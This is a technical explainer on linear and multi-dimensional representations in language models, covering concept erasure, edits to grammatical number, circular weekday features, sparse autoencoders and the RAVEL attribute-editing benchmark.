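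Nonlinear traces can be strong too. After INLP had reduced linear probes for gender to chance, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can hide a property from every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

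Later layers can also restore the property by copying it from another token. To prevent this, the LEACE paper erased the property at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to hidden states already changed by the earlier erasures. Erasing part of speech this way in LLaMA 7B raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the averages, but ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. A large drop in performance after erasure can therefore come from damage to other features, and researchers who used only the older method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

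Correlated properties complicate erasure further. The theorem concerns averages over the whole dataset, so a property can disappear overall and still be readable within a subgroup. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, the gap between how often an existing classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158. Number could likewise vanish on average and remain readable among nouns for people. Erasure can also remove too much. If plural subjects in the sample occur more often with "many" or "these", $\delta$ includes part of that difference, just as a steering vector for politeness can include formality.

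### Reversing number instead of removing it

A model with no information about number should pick the right verb about half the time, but so might a model that the edit damaged in some other way. Reversing the subject's number is a better test, because consistently wrong verbs show that the model treats the edited state as the opposite number.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced AlterRep, a method for editing hidden states, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They use INLP to find eight directions, then move a hidden state to a chosen side of all eight probes' boundaries by reversing the components on the wrong side. They edited how BERT represents clause boundaries and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the missing verb should agree with "skater". If an edit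 marks the verb as part of the clause "the officers love", the verb should agree with "officers" instead. Every layer of BERT encoded the boundary, but only edits in the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar predicts.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used a simpler version of the edit for number itself:

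$$h' = h - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot b_j)\,b_j$$

The $b_j$ are $k$ perpendicular directions from INLP. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the components along these directions, and setting $\alpha = 2$ reverses the signs of those components.

Some of the early evidence that such reversals are possible comes from LSTMs, an older type of language model. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched for the fewest units that would change the verb, while penalising changes to the model's other predictions. Setting five of the 1,300 units to new values at the subject reversed the verb's number in 88.8% of cases. Setting about three units at every token raised this to 99.3%, but more than doubled the disturbance to the model's predictions.

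### Nouns and verbs in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) asked whether BERT uses the same directions for grammatical number in nouns and verbs. They masked the verb in Wikipedia sentences and checked whether BERT preferred the correct form. Linear probes identified number almost perfectly from both nouns and unmasked verbs in every layer. The noun and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions in the early layers and were nearly at right angles in the later ones. Yet a single probe trained on both nouns and verbs also classified them perfectly, so probing alone could not show which directions BERT uses.

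Lasri and colleagues then used INLP to erase number at the subject or at the masked verb, one layer at a time. The table shows how far BERT's accuracy on the verb fell, in percentage points:

| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting vectors) | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
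| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect above layer 0. Removing the verb directions at the subject did no harm, and neither did removing the noun directions at the masked verb. BERT therefore uses different encodings of number for nouns and verbs. INLP removed between 17 and 70 directions for nouns, depending on the layer, but as the two-coordinate example shows, encoding number may not require that many.

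In layer 8, neither erasure lowers accuracy by more than 4 points, and BERT still chooses the right verb. By then, other tokens must also carry the subject's number. Lasri and colleagues found further evidence by blocking attention to the subject. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the masked verb from attending to the subject across several layers, but by up to 40 when they stopped every token from doing so. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

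Hao and Linzen's results fit this account closely. They tested BERT on sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy", and it preferred the correct verb 91.7% of the time. When they reversed the grammatical number encoded at every token in layer 8, BERT preferred the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. When they reversed it only at the subject, BERT preferred the wrong verb 42.5% of the time.

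Whether editing the subject is enough depends on the rest of the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire", only "author" shows the number of the main subject. Editing that word in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy on such sentences close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Here, editing the subject had no effect, either alone or together with "admires".

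In layers 10 to 12, the directions that Hao and Linzen learned from subjects had no effect, even when applied at every token. Directions learned at the main verb had a strong effect in these layers, lowering accuracy to 7.6% in layer 12. This agrees with the erasure experiments of Lasri and colleagues, who found that the verb's number has its own directions and matters only late in the network.

Accuracy close to zero is strong evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding, and the main results held for 25 other BERT models trained from different starting points. The evidence for a single direction is weaker, because the main results come from an edit along eight directions. That edit used $\alpha = 5$, which puts a state on the opposite side, four times as far out as it started. Hao and Linzen found similar but weaker effects with two or four directions and with a smaller $\alpha$, but they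 did not test a single direction.

They also tested whether the subspace isolates number by editing the representations of all words other than nouns and verbs. Edits in the number subspace left BERT's perplexity on those words unchanged, while edits in random eight-dimensional subspaces multiplied it by 52.8 on average. However, a word like "the" or "happy" may have almost no component in the number subspace, so the edit would barely change its representation. A harder test would check whether an edited noun keeps its other properties, such as whether it refers to a person.

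### How a plural passes through Pythia-70M

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can follow grammatical number from one token to the next. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on the parts of Pythia-70M, a six-layer, left-to-right model. In pairs of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", they replaced one SAE feature's value in one sentence with its value from the other and measured the change in the next verb.

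Their measure $B$ compares the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. It gives less weight to verbs that are unlikely in the context, and it discounts edits that change which verbs the model favours or how likely it is to write a verb at all. A feature's strength in making a plural sentence singular is

$$\frac{B_{\text{edited}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

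This score is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if the model then treats the plural sentence exactly like the singular one. The score for inserting a plural is defined the same way, with the two sentences swapped.

Information that a noun is plural first appears in the noun's starting vector, where several SAE features cover plural nouns with different kinds of meaning. One is most active on people, as in "women" and "farmers", and another mostly on objects, as in "lamps" and "trucks". A third covers art, learning and religion. Removing the feature for plural people might therefore also change the model's representation of the noun's meaning, but Solinsky and Pakhomov did not test this.

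After the first MLP, a plural noun also activates feature 134, a more general plural feature. In the last layer, attention carries this information to the final token of the prompt, where feature 966 promotes plural verbs. Setting feature 134 at the noun to its value in the singular sentence moved feature 966 three quarters of the way to its own value in that sentence.

At the output, the model favours singular verbs by default. Plural nouns affect the choice mainly by suppressing this default, and the features that directly promote plural verbs matter less. One of these plural-promoting features also raises the scores of Portuguese "são", French "sont" and Italian "hanno", which suggests the model uses it across languages, but this evidence is only a list of tokens, not a test of agreement in those languages.

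A longer route passes through the word after the subject. In "The dogs that the woman sees", attention copies the information that "dogs" is plural to "that", where a plural feature strengthens a later feature, number 429, and a singular feature suppresses it. Feature 429 marks the main subject as plural and helps the model choose a plural verb after intervening words. A plural subject also weakens the singular feature, so part of the signal for plural verbs comes from reduced suppression of feature 429.

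When the main subject is plural, feature 429 appears on every token of the following clause, which causes errors. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but feature 429 makes a plural verb more likely. Removing it from the last token corrected much of this error. The same edit would make agreement worse at the end of the clause, where the next verb has to agree with "lawyers".

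Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they activated it. In ordinary sentences, however, the feature tracked the number of the noun inside the clause, not that of the main subject. Activating a feature therefore shows what effect it can have, but not whether the model normally uses it that way.

### Why plural features work better than singular ones

A model could mark number with one feature for singular and another for plural, or it could mark only the plural and treat an unmarked noun as singular, which linguists call a privative encoding. Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that Pythia-70M uses a privative encoding. They found plural noun features in all their sentences but singular ones only in the longest.

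They then looked for features of the starting vectors that affected agreement in two larger models. They found three in Gemma 2-2B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, and only one of these seven marked the singular. In each model, one plural feature was the strongest in every kind of sentence:

| Model | Prompt | Removing the plural | Inserting the plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "The men in the park" | 0.63 | 0.26 |
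| Pythia-70M | "The men that the dog sees" | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | "The man that the dogs" | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2-2B | "The men in the park" | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2-2B | "The men that the dog sees" | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2-2B | "The man that the dogs" | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "The men in the park" | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "The men that the dog sees" | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "The man that the dogs" | 0.88 | 0.96 |

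In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural feature works much better than inserting it. The two edits move the state equally far in opposite directions, so their strengths would be equal if the verb preference depended linearly on the feature. The later layers must therefore respond nonlinearly. For "The men that the dog sees", Pythia has eight relevant plural features. The strengths of removing each one separately add up to 3.6, while the strengths of inserting each one separately add up to only 0.79. A strength of 1 is already a complete change, so the effects of the removals can't simply add. Pythia seems to choose a plural verb reliably only when several plural features are present, and otherwise to return to the singular.

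Llama shows the opposite pattern, with insertion stronger than removal in all three kinds of sentence. The case that Llama uses a privative encoding depends on the SAE having found mostly plural features, but SAE training may itself favour that result. Because training rewards sparsity, an SAE with a feature for dogs in general can use one fewer feature by letting that feature cover the singular and adding a separate feature only for "dogs". It might do this even if the model marked both singular and plural.

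A privative encoding can still use a single direction, with singular nouns at 0 and plural nouns at 1. A mirror-image edit would then turn 1 into −1 but leave 0 unchanged, so it could make plural nouns singular but not the reverse. Making a singular noun plural would require adding a fixed amount along the direction. Hao and Linzen's mirror-image edit made BERT wrong in 84.6% of cases. If plurals were about half of the test sentences, an edit that worked only on them could not have caused that many errors. BERT therefore probably represents singular and plural on opposite sides of zero, at least in layer 8.

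### Choosing where to make the change

Gemma's main plural feature is the best evidence for how much one direction can do. Removing it from the noun's starting vector is alone enough to make the model treat a plural as a singular when the verb directly follows the noun. When other words come between them, removing it closes about half the gap. These replications covered only the starting vectors, so it is unknown whether Gemma and Llama also pass grammatical number between tokens by the routes found in Pythia.

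The LEACE theorem's guarantee of one sufficient direction is also limited to one set of hidden states, such as subjects in layer 4. Masked verbs in layer 11 are another set, with their own averages and $\delta$. Pooling the two sets doesn't solve this. When Lasri and colleagues erased number with directions learned from nouns and verbs together, the edit lowered accuracy at the subject but had little effect at the masked verb.

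For "the men in the park", an early edit would have to use the noun direction at "men", before attention has copied the number elsewhere. A late edit would have to use the verb direction at "park", because a left-to-right model predicts the verb from that token. The early edit would probably affect everything that later depends on the number of "men", including whether the model continues with "they" or "he". The late edit could change "are" to "is" while the model still represents the men as plural. That would isolate the verb form but make the sentence ungrammatical.

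## Days of the week and other features with more than one dimension

One direction can be enough to represent grammatical number because number has only two values, but there are seven weekdays, and their order repeats. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days in order around a circle, and the months around another. Moving two days ahead means rotating around the circle by a fixed angle, and adding the same vector to every day can't do that.

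### The geometry of a week

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day $k$ at the angle $2\pi k/7$, which leaves about 51 degrees between neighbours:

$$p_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

These positions are relative to the centre of the circle. All seven days share the vector from the origin to the centre, so it can indicate that a word is a weekday but not which one.

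Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.223, 0.975), so the vector between them is (−1.223, 0.975). The vector from Thursday to Saturday is (0.678, −1.409). Both have length 1.56, but their cosine is −0.90, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Adding the Monday-to-Wednesday vector to Thursday gives (−2.124, 1.409), which is at an angle of 146 degrees, while Thursday is at 154 degrees. The edited state is therefore still closest to Thursday, but 2.5 times as far from the centre as Thursday is.

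Averaging over more days doesn't help. The seven positions on the circle sum to zero, so the vectors from each day to the day two later also sum to zero. A difference of means over all seven pairs would therefore contain nothing from the circle.

A rotation works for every day:

$$p_{k+2} = R\,p_k, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} -0.223 & -0.975\\ 0.975 & -0.223\end{pmatrix}$$

This is a linear map, but not the addition of a vector. When applied only within the plane of the circle, it leaves everything perpendicular to that plane unchanged.

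A single direction can still detect a single day. Wednesday has a reading of 1 along its own direction, while Tuesday and Thursday have 0.62 and the other days less, so a cut-off at 0.8 picks out Wednesday. But adding Wednesday's direction to Monday gives $p_0 + p_2 = 1.25\,p_1$, which points in Tuesday's direction. The pentagon in the toy network had the same problem. Removing Wednesday's direction doesn't erase the information about which day it is either, because the seven days still have different readings along the other axis of the plane. Erasing that information requires removing both directions.

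### When a feature needs two dimensions

A feature with two coordinates may only be a combination of two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either statistically independent or form a mixture. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent. In a mixture, $b$ is constant for some share of the inputs and varies for the rest. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and only one occurred at a time. A feature that no rotation and shift can divide in either way is irreducible.

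A perfect circle is irreducible because its coordinates are not independent (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Real hidden states are noisier, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. For weekdays in GPT-2, each coordinate gave at least 0.95 bits of information about the other, however they rotated the axes. They also found that the best-placed narrow band around a line contained 47.5% of the points, which is lower than for typical groups of SAE features but high for a circle. This figure cannot be zero for seven separate points, because a line can always pass through two of them.

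These statistics therefore don't rule out seven one-dimensional features that never occur together and happen to lie in the same plane. The order of the days is better evidence for a circle, because we wouldn't expect unrelated features to place Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Positions between the days are also meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" is a little towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" is a little towards Sunday.

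Engels and colleagues found the circles without looking specifically for weekdays. They grouped the decoder directions of an SAE by cosine similarity, reconstructed hidden states from one group at a time, and examined the results along their principal components. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is more like a cone.

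### Changing the day in a calendar problem

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 weekday problems and 143 of the 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles in its hidden states but answered only 8 and 10, so having them doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

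The researchers then changed the starting day. They trained a linear probe to map the first five principal components of the hidden state at "Monday" to the day's position on a circle. To replace Monday with Friday, they set the hidden state to its average over all the prompts, then moved it within the circle's plane to Friday's position. They took that position from the label "Friday" rather than from the hidden state of a prompt about Friday.

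In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest alone, perhaps because the rest of the state still contained traces of the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

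This is strong evidence of causation, but it doesn't test isolation, because the averaging removes everything else specific to the prompt. In these prompts that was little more than the number of days to add, but in a story about a particular Monday, the same edit would remove much more.

Engels and colleagues also moved the state to points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. A circular feature predicts this, but so would seven separate directions if the one with the highest reading determined the answer, because they would divide the plane into the same wedges. The experiment also does not show that Mistral uses rotation to add two days.

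In layer 8 of Mistral, edits with the trained probe left the target answer's score an average of 2.58 above the original answer's, compared with 2.01 for edits in the plane found by the SAE. At layer 6, the probe from layer 8 no longer worked, but the SAE's plane from layer 8 still gave a margin of 2.32. The SAE was trained without weekday labels, so its plane is less likely to be an artifact of these prompts.

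### Curves in more than two dimensions

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted the circles of days and months from Mistral in three dimensions and found that they also weave up and down along a third component, which the flat plots had hidden. Rotating Monday to Wednesday in the plane would leave Monday's position along the third component unchanged and could put the state where no weekday lies. Moving it to Wednesday's average position in all three dimensions avoids this.

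Modell and colleagues describe such features as manifolds, which here means curves or surfaces that may bend through several dimensions. They write a hidden state as

$$h = \sum_f \rho_f\,v_f$$

where $\rho_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ and $v_f$ is a vector of length 1 in that feature's subspace. The ordinary linear representation hypothesis keeps $v_f$ fixed. Here it can move within the subspace as the value changes, for instance from Monday to Tuesday.

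If similar values always have similar vectors and different values have different ones, the curve must have the same basic shape as the concept, such as a loop for dates or an open curve for years. The spacing along the curve can still be uneven. GPT-2 arranges the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order, but recent years are further apart. Distances along the curve closely matched differences in $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, so an edit that moves a vector a fixed distance along the curve would change the year by much more early in the century than late in it.

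A straight line would be enough to store a year, but Modell and colleagues suggest that bending the line lets later layers compute more with linear maps. If the points lie on a straight line, a linear map can compute only a multiple of the value plus a constant. If the curve also bends in proportion to the square of the value, a linear map can compute the square as well.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where the bending has a clear use. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model tracks the number of characters in the current line. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions, even though a linear probe predicted the count very well ($R^2$ = 0.985).

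The model has to compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and attention compares vectors by multiplying them by learned matrices and taking a dot product. If both quantities lay along single directions, the result would be proportional to their product, which keeps growing instead of peaking where the two nearly match. If they lie along curves, the matrices can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the dot product peaks just before the line is full. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this. The cosine between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 afterwards.

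Vectors along a curve can also all have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. If the counts from 1 to 150 were equally spaced along one direction starting at zero, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1.

Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line by editing its state only within the six dimensions. They subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Removing the subspace greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. This is better evidence of isolation than the weekday experiments provide, though a loss averaged over all other tokens could hide small side effects.

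### How an ordinary SAE covers a curve

An SAE gives each feature one fixed direction, so it needs several features to approximate a curve. Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and ten of its features tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and together they reproduced the curve with slight kinks. No single feature stands for 42 characters, and strengthening one pushes the model's state towards the middle of that feature's range.

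The sparsity penalty is lower when each day has its own direction, even though the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every weekday on the circle. With those four, Tuesday, at (0.623, 0.782), needs two active features with a total activation of 1.41, and the average total over the week is 1.27. With seven directions, every day needs one active feature at strength 1, so both the number of active features and their total activation are lower on average.

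Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. If a feature fills part of a $d$-dimensional subspace and only $k < d$ directions may be active at once, the number of directions needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the length of the feature's vector and $C$ is a constant. For a continuous circle with one active direction, 32 evenly spaced directions keep the error within 10%, and 63 keep it within 5%. The number grows much faster in higher dimensions. However, the bound assumes that the feature takes values in every direction within some region of its subspace. Seven separate weekdays need only seven directions, and a thin curve through six dimensions needs far fewer than the formula gives for $d = 6$.

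In principle, an SAE could represent a whole curve with one small group of features that is active at every point. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this capture and tested for it with five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B. None of the designs achieved it. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features, well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupies. Most SAEs mixed narrow features with broad, partly redundant ones, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Among the features for calendar years, some followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade.

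In artificial data with 48 known shapes, a TopK SAE captured the shapes best when about four features were active per input. With fewer, it broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, it spread them over redundant features. A language model contains features of many different dimensions, so no single number of active features is likely to suit them all.

Editing a curve therefore requires finding all the SAE features that cover it. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues used to find the circles, failed to group features for colours, days and temperature correctly. For example, features on opposite sides of a circle belong together but point in opposite directions. Measures of which features tend to be active together or exclude each other did better. This comparison used only three features for each concept, so it doesn't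 show that clustering by cosine generally fails.

### What a wider dictionary gains

More SAE features give a closer approximation, but the gains can be slow. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, compared 844 public SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. At a given sparsity, they describe the reconstruction error of an SAE with $n$ features as

$$L(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha} + B$$

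where $\alpha$ sets how quickly a wider dictionary helps and $B$ is the error that remains however wide it gets. Five sixths of the way through the models, $\alpha$ was about 0.15 when they fitted the formula without $B$. At that rate, halving the error takes a dictionary about 100 times as wide.

The exponent was lower in layers whose hidden states formed a more strongly curved shape overall. Curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues used 150 artificial manifolds to separate their effects. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly SAEs improved as they got wider. Curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest width tested, and SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly.

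It is still unclear whether curvature leaves a permanent error in language models. Zaher and colleagues could estimate $B$ in only six layers, and the public SAEs had different training budgets at different widths. They also measured whole layers, so their results don't show which features are curved.

### SAEs with subspaces instead of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi change the SAE so that its basic unit is a group of directions. For each group $k$, the encoder computes several coordinates, $E_k h$, which may be negative. The SAE keeps the $s$ groups whose coordinate vectors are longest, sets the others to zero, and adds up the decoded results. Training minimises

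$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_*$$

where $D_k$ is the group's decoder. The second term adds up the singular values of $D_k E_k$, which measure how strongly the group uses each of its dimensions, and so discourages it from using more than it needs. Nothing penalises individual coordinates. A group that contains the weekday circle costs the same on Tuesday as on Monday, so dividing the circle among several groups gains nothing.

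Researchers compared 4,096 groups of six directions in GPT-2 with ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of 24,576 features. All allowed about 120 active numbers per token. A linear classifier using a single group identified which weekday, month, colour or other member of a family a text mentioned with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% using up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. Absorption, the gaps in a general feature that more specific ones fill, averaged 23.9% for the groups on such families and 46.4% for the best ordinary SAE. However, the groups gave slightly worse reconstruction, and short descriptions predicted their activity less well than that of single features.

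The removal test used Mistral 7B and prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Dalili and Mahdavi picked the group that best detected weekday names, removed the hidden state's component in that group's eight-dimensional subspace at "Monday" in layer 8, and added up the probabilities of all seven weekday names as the next token. They did the same for months:

| Removed from the hidden state | Probability of a month name | Probability of a weekday name |
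|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subspace of the selected group | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Subspace of the next-best group for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Subspace of the group for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random subspace of eight dimensions | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Random vector as long as the removed component | 86.2% | 89.7% |

A random subspace is a weak control because eight random dimensions out of Mistral's 4,096 contain only about 0.2% of a typical state's squared length. The random vector of equal length is a fairer control, and it also had almost no effect. The edits separated the two concepts well, since removing the weekday subspace lowered the probability of month names by only 1.4 points. However, about half the original probability of weekday names remained, so the model must have other ways to predict a weekday.

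The test adds up all seven names, so replacing Monday with Friday would count as no change. It therefore shows that the group matters for writing some weekday, but a single direction towards the centre of the circle might also control that. In a related test, Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the weekday with an unrelated noun and added one fixed vector to the noun's hidden state. This raised the probability of a weekday name from 5.0% to 80.1%, so one direction is enough to make a weekday likely, though choosing which day takes the plane.

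### Which linear hypothesis survives

The circles are evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis requires every feature to have a single direction. Engels and colleagues agree that a plane is a linear subspace, and say they use "non-linear" to mean only that the subspace has more than one dimension.

A broader version survives, in which a hidden state is a sum of contributions from many small subspaces that are nearly at right angles to one another. This version is easier to satisfy, because any 150 points fit in a 150-dimensional subspace. It is a substantial claim about the character count only because six dimensions are nearly enough to represent it.

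It is also unclear how many features need the broader version. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples besides days, months and years, and could not tell whether others are rare or their method missed them. Bhalla and colleagues call curved features ubiquitous, but they chose most of their examples, such as age and temperature, because the values vary smoothly. Their automatic search did find one they had not chosen, a curve for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

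## Changing a city's country without changing its language

A model can answer questions about a city's country, language, continent and time zone from the same hidden state. Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL test to find out whether researchers can change one of these attributes without changing the others. An ideal edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The best method compared here changes the targeted attribute of a city in about three quarters of cases and preserves the others in about nine tenths. It edits a trained subspace of 128 directions, and researchers disagree about whether such subspaces reflect how a model normally works.

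### How the test computes its scores

RAVEL covers 3,552 cities and six attributes of each: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. (It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.) Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on 800 cities and a set of question wordings, on which it answered 97.1% of questions correctly before any edits. They made their edits at the last token of the city's name, when the model has read all of it.

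Each edit is an interchange intervention that moves the part of the hidden state for attribute $A$ from a text about city $E'$ into a question about city $E$. With $n$ attributes, the scores are

$$\text{Cause}(A) = P(\text{answer about } A = A_{E'})$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A} P(\text{answer about } B = B_E)$$

and the overall score is their average, which is still about 50% for an edit that changes nothing.

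Take an edit that moves only the country from Tokyo to Paris:

| Question about Paris | Original answer | Answer that counts as correct | Answer if Paris were really in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
| Language | French | French | French or Japanese |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| Time zone | Paris time | Paris time | Tokyo time |
| Latitude | 49° north | 49° north | 46° north or less |
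| Longitude | 2° east | 2° east | 122° east or more |

If the model answered as in the third column, both scores would be 1. If it kept French but otherwise gave answers that fit a city in Japan, the cause score would be 1 and the isolation score only 1/5, for an average of 0.6. To get a perfect score, the model must say that the city is in Japan and also in Europe, so RAVEL measures whether a model stores attributes separably, not whether its answers are consistent. Language is the fairest of the five attributes to hold fixed, because a city's country usually predicts its language but doesn't determine it.

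### Learning which part to replace

The most successful methods in these tests are versions of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by trial and error:

1. Choose a layer, a token and a number of directions, $k$. Start with $k$ random directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, as the rows of a matrix $R$.
2. Run the model on a text about Tokyo and save the hidden state $h'$.
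3. Run it on "Paris is in the country of" and replace the hidden state $h$ with $h + R^{\top}R\,(h'-h)$.
4. Let the model finish, and compute a loss that is low if it gives "Japan" a high probability.
5. Adjust $R$ to lower the loss, keeping its rows perpendicular and of length 1. Leave the model's own weights alone, and repeat with other pairs of cities.

The formula in step 3 replaces the readings along the chosen directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. Suppose $R$ has the single row (0.6, 0.8, 0), the state for Paris is (1, 0, 2) and the state for Tokyo is (0, 2, 5). Their readings are 0.6 and 1.6, so the edit adds 1 unit of the direction to the Paris state, giving (1.6, 0.8, 2). The new reading is 1.6, the same as Tokyo's, and the third coordinate is still 2.

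Nothing in this loss discourages side effects. If carrying over the fact that people in Tokyo speak Japanese makes "Japan" more likely, DAS has every reason to include it. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a term for every attribute that must stay fixed:

$$L = L_{\text{change}}(A) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A} L_{\text{keep}}(B)$$

Here $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low if the edited model still gives the original answer, for example "French" after "People in Paris speak".

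The researchers tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions out of 4,096, and for most attributes 512 or 2,048 scored best. The need for many directions isn't surprising, because the cities in RAVEL belong to 158 countries. The average states for 158 groups can differ along up to 157 dimensions, while the averages for singular and plural differ along only one. So even if DAS succeeds here, that isn't evidence that a particular country, let alone "country" in general, has its own direction.

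### What separates the attributes and what does not

Huang and colleagues compared DAS with several other ways of choosing what to swap. For PCA, they used the principal components that best predicted the attribute, and they chose SAE features in the same way. Another method learned a mask that selects individual coordinates of the hidden state. The table gives results in percent for cities that the researchers had not used in training:

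| Method | Country, cause | Country, isolation | Language, cause | Language, isolation | Average over six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 58.6 | 36.3 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 38.7 |
| SAE features | 70.0 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 91.8 | 52.8 |
| Selected coordinates | 70.6 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 74.0 | 36.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 86.4 | 73.4 |

PCA does worse than leaving the model unchanged would. The SAE averaged 52.8%, but its edits to country usually worked and damaged the other attributes, while its edits to language did almost nothing. DAS was the best at changing the target attribute but among the worst at preserving the others. Adding the multi-task terms raised the isolation score for country by more than 50 points and lowered the cause score by 18, a good tradeoff if the aim is to change one attribute alone.

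Multi-task DAS was much less reliable for language when the cities were familiar but the wording of the question was new. Cause fell to 20.0% while isolation stayed at 90.3%, so the average of 55% is barely above that of an edit that does nothing. With unfamiliar verbs, where the goal was to change, for example, the past tense without changing the definition, isolation was 90.2% but cause was only 8.8%. Training with the extra terms can evidently produce edits that avoid side effects by hardly changing anything, which is hard to see from an average score.

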